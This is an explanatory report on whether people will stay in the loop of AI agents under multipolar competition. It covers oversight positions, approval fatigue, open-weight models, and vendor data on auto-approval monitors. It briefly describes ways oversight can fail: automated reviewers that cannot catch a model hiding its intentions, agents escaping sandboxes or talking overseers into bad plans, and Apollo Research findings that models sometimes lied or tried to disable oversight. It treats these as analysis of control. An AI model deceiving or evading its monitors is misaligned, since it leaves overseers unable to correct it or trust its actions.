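# Will people stay in the loop when many advanced AI models compete?

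## What it means for a person to be in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must make a decision before an automated system can go past a given point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train a model further.

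Everyday use is looser. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found that technology companies use the phrase for people who type instructions into a chatbot, people who check its finished work, and people who take over at key moments. For example, OpenAI's Operator handed control back to the user when a task required a password or payment details. Operator was an early agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. A forecast that people will "stay in the loop" as AI improves could easily be right about one of these arrangements and wrong about another.

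### In, on and over the loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and sends a payment.

A clerk is in the loop if an AI agent's bank connection stays locked until the clerk approves each payment, so no payments go out while the clerk is away. The clerk is on the loop if the agent pays by itself, even when the clerk is away, but the clerk can watch a list of outgoing payments and stop any of them. A finance director is over the loop if they set the rules (pay up to €2,000, only to suppliers already on file, never to a changed bank account) and look at the totals each month, while nobody examines individual payments.

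Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the real difference between being "in" and "on" the loop is causal, which the spatial wording hides. A process with a person in the loop produces nothing without that person's contribution, while a process with a person on the loop runs by default and the person can redirect it. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes within a set time. In the accounts office, that is the change from "click to pay" to "pays in two hours unless you object". The screen might look almost the same, but the payment now goes through if the clerk does nothing.

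A person's control also depends on when they review the agent's work. A clerk who reads the day's payments before the bank sends them can still stop a bad one, while an auditor who reads the log on Friday can change only how the agent treats next week's invoices. Baum and Laux call the auditor's position asynchronous. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a working case, in which tutors periodically review records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers.

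Control from over the loop comes close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, which they class as a further form of being on the loop. They require that the person be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A limit that nobody can revise is just part of the design. They also expect this form to remain workable for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to react to each action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list what the limits should cover: the data an agent may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A company could let its agent read every supplier's file and flag suspected duplicates, but give it no means of moving money.

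One agent can work under all three arrangements at once. Payments above €10,000 might need a person's approval, smaller ones might go out after a two-hour hold, and the director's rules might govern both. Whether the agent has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

Practitioners seem to expect people to move along this range. Nearly all those interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the default today, and many expected people to move to being on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. These are expectations, not measurements of what companies have done.

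### Four places where a person can decide

People in the loop differ in what they control, as well as in the kind of control they have. Four decision points are common, and the invoice agent has all of them.

| Place of decision | The question in the invoice example | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Should this €1,840 go to this supplier? | A clerk |
| A plan or a finished task | Is this week's list of 300 payments right? | The head of accounts |
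| Deployment of a system | Should the agent have access to the bank account, and for which suppliers? | The finance director |
| Development of the next model | What should the next model learn, and is it ready for release? | Staff at the AI developer |

Hospitals already divide authority in much this way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a radiologist overrides one output of an AI tool, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use. They work from different information and at a different pace, so if one of them loses their role, we can infer little about whether the others will keep theirs.

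Suppose that after a year of clean records, the company stops requiring the clerk's click for payments under €2,000. The clerk no longer holds the first place in the loop for those payments, but the head of accounts still approves the weekly list, the finance director can still cut off the bank access, and people at the developer still choose what the next model will be. A year later, the company might drop the weekly list too and keep only the decisions about deployment. Someone counting clicks would then conclude that people had left the loop, even though the same people could still switch the agent off.

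A person who approves plans instead of single actions has less control over what the agent does. They don't review each step, and the agent may have to handle an invoice that the plan did not cover. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but this assumption is sometimes false.

Keeping a person in the loop where an AI system is used also doesn't guarantee that people stay in the loop where it is developed. A company could keep its clerk clicking to approve invoices for decades while the developer hands the development loop over to AI systems. That loop is the cycle of choosing, running and judging the research and training that produce the next model. Every invoice would then have a human in the loop, but no person would have decided what sort of system was reading the invoices. Neither the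 company nor its suppliers have a role in this fourth place in any case.

### Nominal and effective oversight

The definitions so far concern only a person's position. Oversight is effective when the person has the information, time, skill and power to catch and stop a bad action, and nominal when the person is merely present.

Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the bank account number. To catch this, the clerk who approves payments needs a screen that shows the new number beside the old one, not just a name, an amount and a green tick. She needs more than the four seconds she has for each payment when several hundred are waiting. She also needs to know that a changed account number is a common sign of fraud, and her "reject" button has to stop the payment before the money is sent. If any of these is missing, the payment goes through with a human approval on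 record.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. They require an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, and they note that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Intentions are a useful addition to the four tests above, because a clerk whose bonus depends on invoices cleared per hour may have the information, the time, the skill and a working button, and still approve a fraudulent invoice.

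A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux observe that this happens when someone must click "approve" for every decision but does so without judgement. They define oversight as a corrective role that a person plays from outside the process, so a clerk who both runs the payments and polices them holds two conflicting roles. Someone on the loop with good alarms and a working freeze button may protect the company better than a clerk with 400 clicks to get through. Moving a person out of the loop is therefore not necessarily a loss of control. But Baum and Laux also warn that watching a process demands vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part in it.

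Approval fatigue and automation bias cause much of the failure in human review. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. There are now usage data on how strongly they affect people who supervise today's agents. There is also an incentive to be vague about what being in the loop means. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with "greenwashing", for talk of a human in the loop that serves mainly to make a system look as good as possible.

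The same tests apply at senior levels. A finance director who sees only a monthly total, or a release committee that gets the safety results on the morning of the launch, oversees in name only.

### Several developers, none far ahead

The debate about the future uses three more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. A multipolar world has several comparably capable AI systems or developers, none of which dominates.

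The field is now multipolar, at least among companies. Leading models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on a capability index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to hold the lead through June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

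That count overstates the turnover somewhat, because it includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, and GPT-5 took it from o3-pro, all of them OpenAI models. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. The field looks less even among countries. In a separate comparison, with data to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

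Competition also comes from models that anyone can download. These are called open-weight models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The average is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs do not always release their best systems.

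*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the indexes differ, this does not show that the gap has narrowed since May, but it gives no sign that the gap has widened. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at more than half a year for cyber capabilities.

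Open weights matter here because whoever runs a model sets the approval rules. When a company rents a closed model, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse some requests, impose terms of use or close the account. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has no supplier with these powers. *Over 60% of the AI Models Companies Use Became "Made in China" in a Year and a Half* (@IT, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack on its systems. Their built-in guardrails blocked the request, so Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model without those restrictions.

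Refusing a request is different from waiting for approval, but a company that runs a model itself can control both. If every leading developer made its agents wait for a person to click before moving money, a company that found this too expensive could run a model a few months older without the approval step. A cautious company could also keep an approval step that no supplier's update can remove.

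We should therefore ask at which of the four places people will stay in the loop, for which tasks, and for how long. Someone can check the answers to these narrower questions. For example, an investigator in 2030 could check whether the bank connection still waits for a person before making small supplier payments, then submit a false invoice to see whether that person catches it.

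## The argument that people will stay in the loop

Most applications built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and today's agents, do nothing until a person asks. Many stop again before a step that would be hard to undo. Some people expect this to last through AGI and superintelligence because buyers will have many comparable models to choose from. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

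1. Language-model applications now work on human instruction and approval.
2. This is true across rival suppliers, so it does not depend on one firm's choice.
3. Buyers want control, and so do the people who answer for errors.
4. These reasons will still apply when the models are far more capable.

So people will go on overseeing AI at the level of AGI and beyond.

The first three premises mostly describe the present, and the last is a forecast. Someone could therefore accept everything the argument claims about today's market and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion also does not specify which things people will approve, whether payments, plans, deployments or new models. Writers who defend the view in print are more specific about what people will approve, and they claim less.

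### What its defenders predict

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that companies can control AI agents with ordinary management methods. Organisations have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own ends, and have learned to supervise them. One method is least privilege, which means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. Lee thinks this is easier with software than with staff. A company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each task and confine it to a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) with only the files it needs. It can then judge the result without having to watch the individual steps, and delete the copy if the result is poor.

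For high-stakes decisions, he expects that someone will still write a proposal and the people affected will review it before anyone in the organisation carries it out. He expects AI to draft more of the proposals and help with the reviews, but he thinks people will insist on proposals they can understand.

Readers of Understanding AI objected that a bodyguard or an army cannot wait for a review. Lee replied that militaries would delegate tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. He can easily imagine a drone deciding when to fire at its assigned target. He finds it harder to imagine a military automating the instructions each drone receives, and harder still to imagine machines deciding how many drones to send to part of a battlefield.

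Drexler (2019) made the same distinction earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and addressed rivalry most directly. He proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one agent with its own goals. People would set the objectives, and each service would have a bounded task with limits on its time, resources and side effects.

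Drexler expects competition to shift fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, to machines. Strategic decisions differ because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria are often unclear. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a person can use its abilities and still make the choice. Choosing a strategy slowly doesn't prevent a fast response. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler concludes that senior people will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

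In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan compared future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software work to begin with. People still have to decide what to build, and to understand the product well enough to answer for it.

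None of these writers predicts that people will keep approving every action. Lee would let agents act freely inside a sandbox, and Drexler gives tactical decisions to machines. Drexler also expects people to be able to step back from developing AI. He distinguishes participating in research, which can slow it down, from guiding its aims and monitoring it for danger. In his account, participation is optional, but people continue to guide and monitor it from outside the research cycle. In this report's terms, people would no longer be in the loop of basic AI research but would remain on or over it.

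The defenders also rely less on the number of suppliers than the popular argument does. Lee and Drexler argue that people can stay in the loop despite rivalry, but neither argues that rivalry keeps them there.

### Preference for control, or distrust of the models

The premise about today's applications is broadly true, but the forecast depends on why people approve actions. They may do it because they like to decide, in which case approval could survive any improvement in the models. But if they do it because the models make mistakes, approval should decline as the models make fewer.

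Lee's own experience doesn't suggest a strong preference for staying in the loop. He tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked his permission before it ran potentially harmful commands on his computer. He often did not understand what the agent wanted to do or why, and he grew tired of the requests, which took up his attention and gave him little control. He began to give it blanket permission for many common commands, as he reports in Understanding AI, although he hadn't established that it was safe.

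Narayanan's research points towards distrust. Reliability was the concern that people cited most when his team looked at why so many use AI for much less than they could. The team therefore measured reliability separately from capability, using two benchmarks and models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Its measures covered four things:

- whether an agent gives consistent results;
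- whether it copes with small changes in its environment;
- whether it can tell when it has failed;
- whether its failures are recoverable.

An accuracy score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can safely hand those tasks over. But if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, the company can't hand over any of them. Capability rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

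Narayanan concludes from this that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running automatically. A general-purpose agent can sort holiday photographs by itself, but someone has to check it if it pays suppliers. A conventional program built only to pay fixed monthly rents can run unattended.

This explains well why people are in the loop today, but it gives no reason to expect them to stay there. Narayanan hopes that reliability will improve and make automation easier. Lee similarly accepts in his replies to readers that people grow comfortable delegating a decision once the stakes are low enough or the system is reliable enough. If they are right, people approve single actions largely because the systems are unreliable, and developers are trying to fix that.

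In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind considers a world in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. He argues that people would still want a person to do some tasks, and would believe that certain moral judgements ought to have a human in the loop.

Susskind's best-known example is chess, and it supports both sides. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team, in the hope that the pair would beat a machine playing alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the best existing chess program in a hundred-game match without losing a game, and Susskind now doubts that a human partner adds anything. Yet chess between people is more popular than ever, because spectators care who is playing as well as who wins.

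Most oversight is closer to centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, than to the human chess that audiences pay to watch. A company that pays a clerk to check invoices wants correct payments, so the clerk keeps her job only as long as she catches errors that the machine misses. A judge passing sentence may be more like the human chess player, if the public thinks that a person ought to make the decision however well a machine would do it.

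Susskind also uses an argument from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work that requires giving up the least other work. He imagines that Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football and leave the knitting to others, because knitting would take time away from his much more valuable football. In the same way, people could have work to do even if machines were better at everything. But having work to do wouldn't give people authority. Approval is also an unlikely task to leave to people, because they are slower and the machine has to wait while they read.

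### Buyers and the people who answer for errors

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals that did. Lee answers in Understanding AI that many organisations could already work much faster with less oversight but choose not to. Someone who signs off on a bad decision at a bank or hospital can lose money, a career or a lawsuit, while people rarely get fired for holding too many meetings. He thinks the gain from speed in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals is small compared with the harm from a serious mistake.

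He adds that the physical world limits how fast most large projects can move. An AI system might one day draw a factory blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build. A week of review would hardly change the opening date, and it might improve the design.

This argument is persuasive when decisions are slow to carry out and an identifiable person bears the consequences of a mistake. Many decisions lack one or both features. Lee himself notes that a video-game start-up might skip formal code review. Securities trading has no construction period in which to fit a week of review.

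Lee also points to lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them. Some got into serious trouble, and the profession learned to check. One reader replied that law and medicine have governing institutions that punish misuse, while other fields may not. Lee expects trial and error to correct excessive trust in general, but that works only if people notice their mistakes and survive them.

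Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting reoffending. They found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and gave safety as a major reason. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress than they do, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples come from the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the speed of adoption.

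Its main example is medicine. Hospitals adopt clinical prediction tools slowly, after long meetings and training sessions, but a study that the reply cites found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decision-making, mostly without going through their institutions. Doctors who ask ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still decide on the treatment, but the hospital no longer controls which system they consult. The example is therefore weak evidence that people stop deciding about patients, though it does show that institutions can lose control over deployment without ever deciding to give it up.

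AI Futures Project names AI laboratories, governments and militaries as the adopters that matter most. Fear of liability slows a bank's adoption of AI, but it gives less reason to expect caution from laboratories building their next model, because they are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI.

What buyers want can also reduce their control. Drexler, who is otherwise optimistic, makes this point about advice. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *p*, and the advice is worth *v* if followed and nothing otherwise. An adviser built to maximise results maximises *p* × *v*, so it can gain by making the advice more persuasive without making it better. An adviser built to maximise *v* alone has no reason to manipulate the client.

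Developers could build the second kind, but when success depends on demand, the market rewards appeal. Drexler compares the result to news that spreads whether or not it is true. A manager might choose freely among three options from a popular system, each written to please her. She would be in the loop only in name, and competition between suppliers would have made her oversight worse.

### The exception problem with ten suppliers

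Leading models come from about ten developers. Suppose that each of them will keep some form of oversight over the next few years with probability 0.95, for example a rule that its agents must wait for approval before they move money. Suppose also that each decides independently. The probability that all ten keep the rule is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So there is a 40% chance that at least one supplier drops the rule, even though each is very likely to keep it. For a 95% chance that all ten keep it, each would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities, but it is much harder to predict that every supplier will do something than that a typical supplier will.

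However, the suppliers would not decide independently, because they face some of the same laws, customers and price pressures. If each still has a 0.95 chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all ten keep it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how their decisions are related. It is 0.95 if they all make the same decision, perhaps because one law binds them all and either stays in force or doesn't. In that case no supplier would drop the rule alone, but there would be a 5% chance that all ten drop it at once, compared with about one in ten trillion if they decided independently.

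Shared conditions can also change each supplier's 0.95 probability of complying. If an enforced law raised it to 0.99, the chance that all ten comply would be about 90%. If a price war lowered it to 0.80, the chance would be about 11%. The first supplier to drop the rule could start a price war, depending on how much the approval step costs the others.

How much an exception weakens the argument depends on what the argument claims. On these figures, the expected number of suppliers that drop the rule is only one half, so the forecast that most suppliers will keep people in the loop is safe. But it is only slightly more likely than not that no supplier will offer an unsupervised system. The figures don't measure how much harm one such system could do.

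Having many suppliers helps a buyer who wants control, because if ten suppliers decide independently, at least one will almost certainly still offer an approval step. But competition doesn't make buyers use that step if they don't want it.

Users also decide whether people stay in the loop, along with suppliers. Lee's coding agent came with approval requests, but he waived many of them. A company that runs an open-weight model sets its own rules from the start. The number of decision-makers may therefore be closer to the number of users than to the number of developers. If each of 1,000 companies independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping an approval step, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%.

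### Systems more capable than their overseers

The last premise is that today's reasons will still apply to systems unlike any that people have supervised. Lee ends his case in Understanding AI by writing that he doesn't really believe in fast takeoffs (very rapid jumps in AI capability) or superintelligence. One reader replied that much of the argument depends on this belief, because a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. Lee agreed that the core disagreement is over how far intelligence can overcome obstacles such as a lack of knowledge, relationships or physical resources. His case is mainly a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, and is little evidence about who would be in control if it did.

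The same difficulty affects Lee's comparison with human employees. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that several leading models would sometimes lie or try to disable their oversight when they had conflicting goals. Lee considers the situations contrived but the results important, and he points out that organisations have long dealt with scheming people. But their supervisors have been roughly as able as the people they supervised.

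One defense of the premise is that the gap will never become large. On this view, agents built on language models will level off at about the ability of a smart person. Improving the underlying model takes a new training run, which requires weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, so people would have to agree to it. Data and computing power limit progress more than the supply of clever researchers does, so even an agent that did research could not improve itself quickly.

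Results up to mid-2026 show no sign of this ceiling. The lead on Epoch AI's capability index kept changing through June, each time with a higher score, and Narayanan reported in a July keynote that capability had risen dramatically over two years. These results don't rule out a ceiling above the current level, because neither compares the models with people across all cognitive work, but they make it unwise to rely on one.

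Even a ceiling near human level might not protect overseers, because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system could be worse than its overseer at most things but much better at finding software flaws or winning arguments, and one such skill might be enough to defeat the oversight.

In passages that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance in such fields and that people are already close to that limit. AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. The best forecasters were once pundits, then exceptional amateurs known as superforecasters, and then teams of superforecasters with better tools. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the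 current best for the limit.

Even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, overseers would also be less protected than it suggests. A manager who approves a harmful plan usually believes that it is in her company's interest. The system would only have to mislead her about that interest, rather than persuade her to knowingly act against it.

The two sides disagree about timing more than about what extreme capability would mean. AI as Normal Technology claims that its framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, Narayanan thinks many bottlenecks, such as clinical trials, would lie outside the laboratory. AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, but it forecasts rapid but continuous progress. It values human control as an early measure to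 gain time while AI is still close to human ability. It grants that control might work indefinitely, but only if AI remained minimally intelligent and did not act as an agent. Rapid, continuous progress could take AI past the near-human stage without the discontinuity that Narayanan treats as the signal to reconsider.

Drexler assumes that people will have superintelligent advice and argues that they can still choose. His case against giving up control, though, applies "absent high confidence" that AI systems will consistently make choices that fit human preferences. If a long good record gave leaders that confidence, rightly or wrongly, this reason for keeping control would weaken. He also suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make a quick gut choice. That would keep a person in the loop, but without the time, and probably without the information, for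 effective oversight.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler reviewed his report after large language models had arrived and found that AI was still mostly a set of services. But he also concluded that general agents were easier to build than he had thought and that their development "seems likely", though he saw no persuasive case for them. If companies give general agents open-ended goals, people will have fewer chances to set the limits of each task.

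Lee's best reason for expecting people to stay involved is that good decisions require knowledge of context and values as well as intelligence, and some of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. A chief executive may look at a factory blueprint and realise that she forgot to mention an important goal. A supplier may have told her something in private that no AI system has on record. The argument does not depend on a ceiling, because however intelligent the system is, it can do better by asking her.

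This is a good reason to consult people, but it doesn't show that they will keep a veto. For example, an agent could use a chief executive's knowledge by asking her whether the factory needs a second loading bay, then order the steel without waiting for her approval.

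## How often people step in today, and how well they check

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from the companies that sell the agents, because they hold most of the records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command, looking up a patient's record or sending an email.

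### How often people are involved

A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

The 73% figure probably overstates how often people oversee agents. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels by reading each call in its context. When Anthropic checked some labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. For example, it might count a person's message as involvement when the agent was only moderating that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The figure also includes people involved "in some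 way", not just those approving actions, so it can't be used to work out how many agents had to wait for a person.

The data could understate human review, because Anthropic saw each call in isolation and a customer's staff might have checked the agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view. The sample also counts calls rather than companies or tasks, so a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times, while an agent that issues one refund counts once. Some calls came from tests with no real consequences.

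People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the first reason is right, human involvement will fall as agents take on larger tasks, even if nobody decides to reduce it.

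Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own product, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten past sessions.

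Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these people seem to have been directing the work. Experienced users may also attempt harder projects, which need more guidance.

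The agent also decides when to involve a person, so people are sometimes in the loop only because it stopped to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

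The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many users are never away for long. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

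These figures all come from one supplier and a few months around the start of 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Agents in other fields work with varying autonomy. When Claude rated groups of similar calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

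Findings about programmers may not generalise to other professions, because programmers can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects that this could make trust in AI grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance. Professionals in those fields might keep approving actions one by one for longer than programmers do, but their approval might be a weaker check because they would find it harder to tell a good answer from a bad one.

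### An automated check replaces the click

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic then introduced a mode, at first as an optional preview, in which an automated check rather than the user reviews the agent's actions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic later extended the option to the Pro plan (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*).

On 14 August 2026 the option became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. Large business customers still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October Anthropic said the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users can switch back, and administrators can turn the check off for a whole organisation.

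Anthropic's main argument for the change was that approving the old prompts had become a habit. Users approved 97% of them, or 93% according to an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By contrast, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so people evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But the two rejection rates measure different things, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

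Many users were already avoiding the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, allowing any command that begins with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, and so do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. So fewer people were in the loop than the old default suggested, and some of those who now have an automated check previously had none.

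The check is a second AI model that examines a proposed action before it runs. In Anthropic's original design, it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It looks for actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

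An AI model has taken the user's place in the loop for single actions. The user is now on the loop, and whoever sets the rules is over it. Anthropic lists keeping humans in control as the first of its five principles for trustworthy agents. The new default fits that principle if control means being able to intervene, but not if it means deciding each step.

People are still in the loop, but they now review finished tasks instead of approving each action. Adobe, for example, uses auto mode to build and check product pages, and its engineers then review the finished changes. At Nuro, research agents work overnight and propose changes for people to review in the morning. This works well for code, which is harmless until somebody merges it, but people can't take back an email or a payment when they review it the next morning.

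### What other suppliers have done

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, where Codex may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Instead, a separate agent reviewed them, approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it stopped to ask the user only three times rather than 720.

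Auto-review replaces only some approvals. Codex's requests to operate other applications on a user's computer still go to the user, according to OpenAI's documentation. Auto-review's developers, Trębacz and colleagues, also warn that it cannot protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

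Cursor, another coding tool, has made its own automated reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. In its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor calls the feature a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises users who need strict control to approve calls themselves.

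Microsoft keeps people in the loop by default in its editor, Visual Studio Code, at least for sessions with GitHub's Copilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual permissions as the standard setting. Users can instead allow everything, or choose "Assisted permissions", in which a model assesses each call and the user must confirm any it does not approve. In April, GitHub (2026) announced a preview of an even freer mode, Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. Microsoft's June release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026), describe Autopilot as "enabled by default". Since new sessions still start with manual permissions, this seems to mean that users can now select Autopilot without first switching the feature on.

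Employers can also decide whether their staff may skip permission prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot users from bypassing these prompts automatically. This deployment decision keeps a person in the loop for single actions, even if that person would rather not be.

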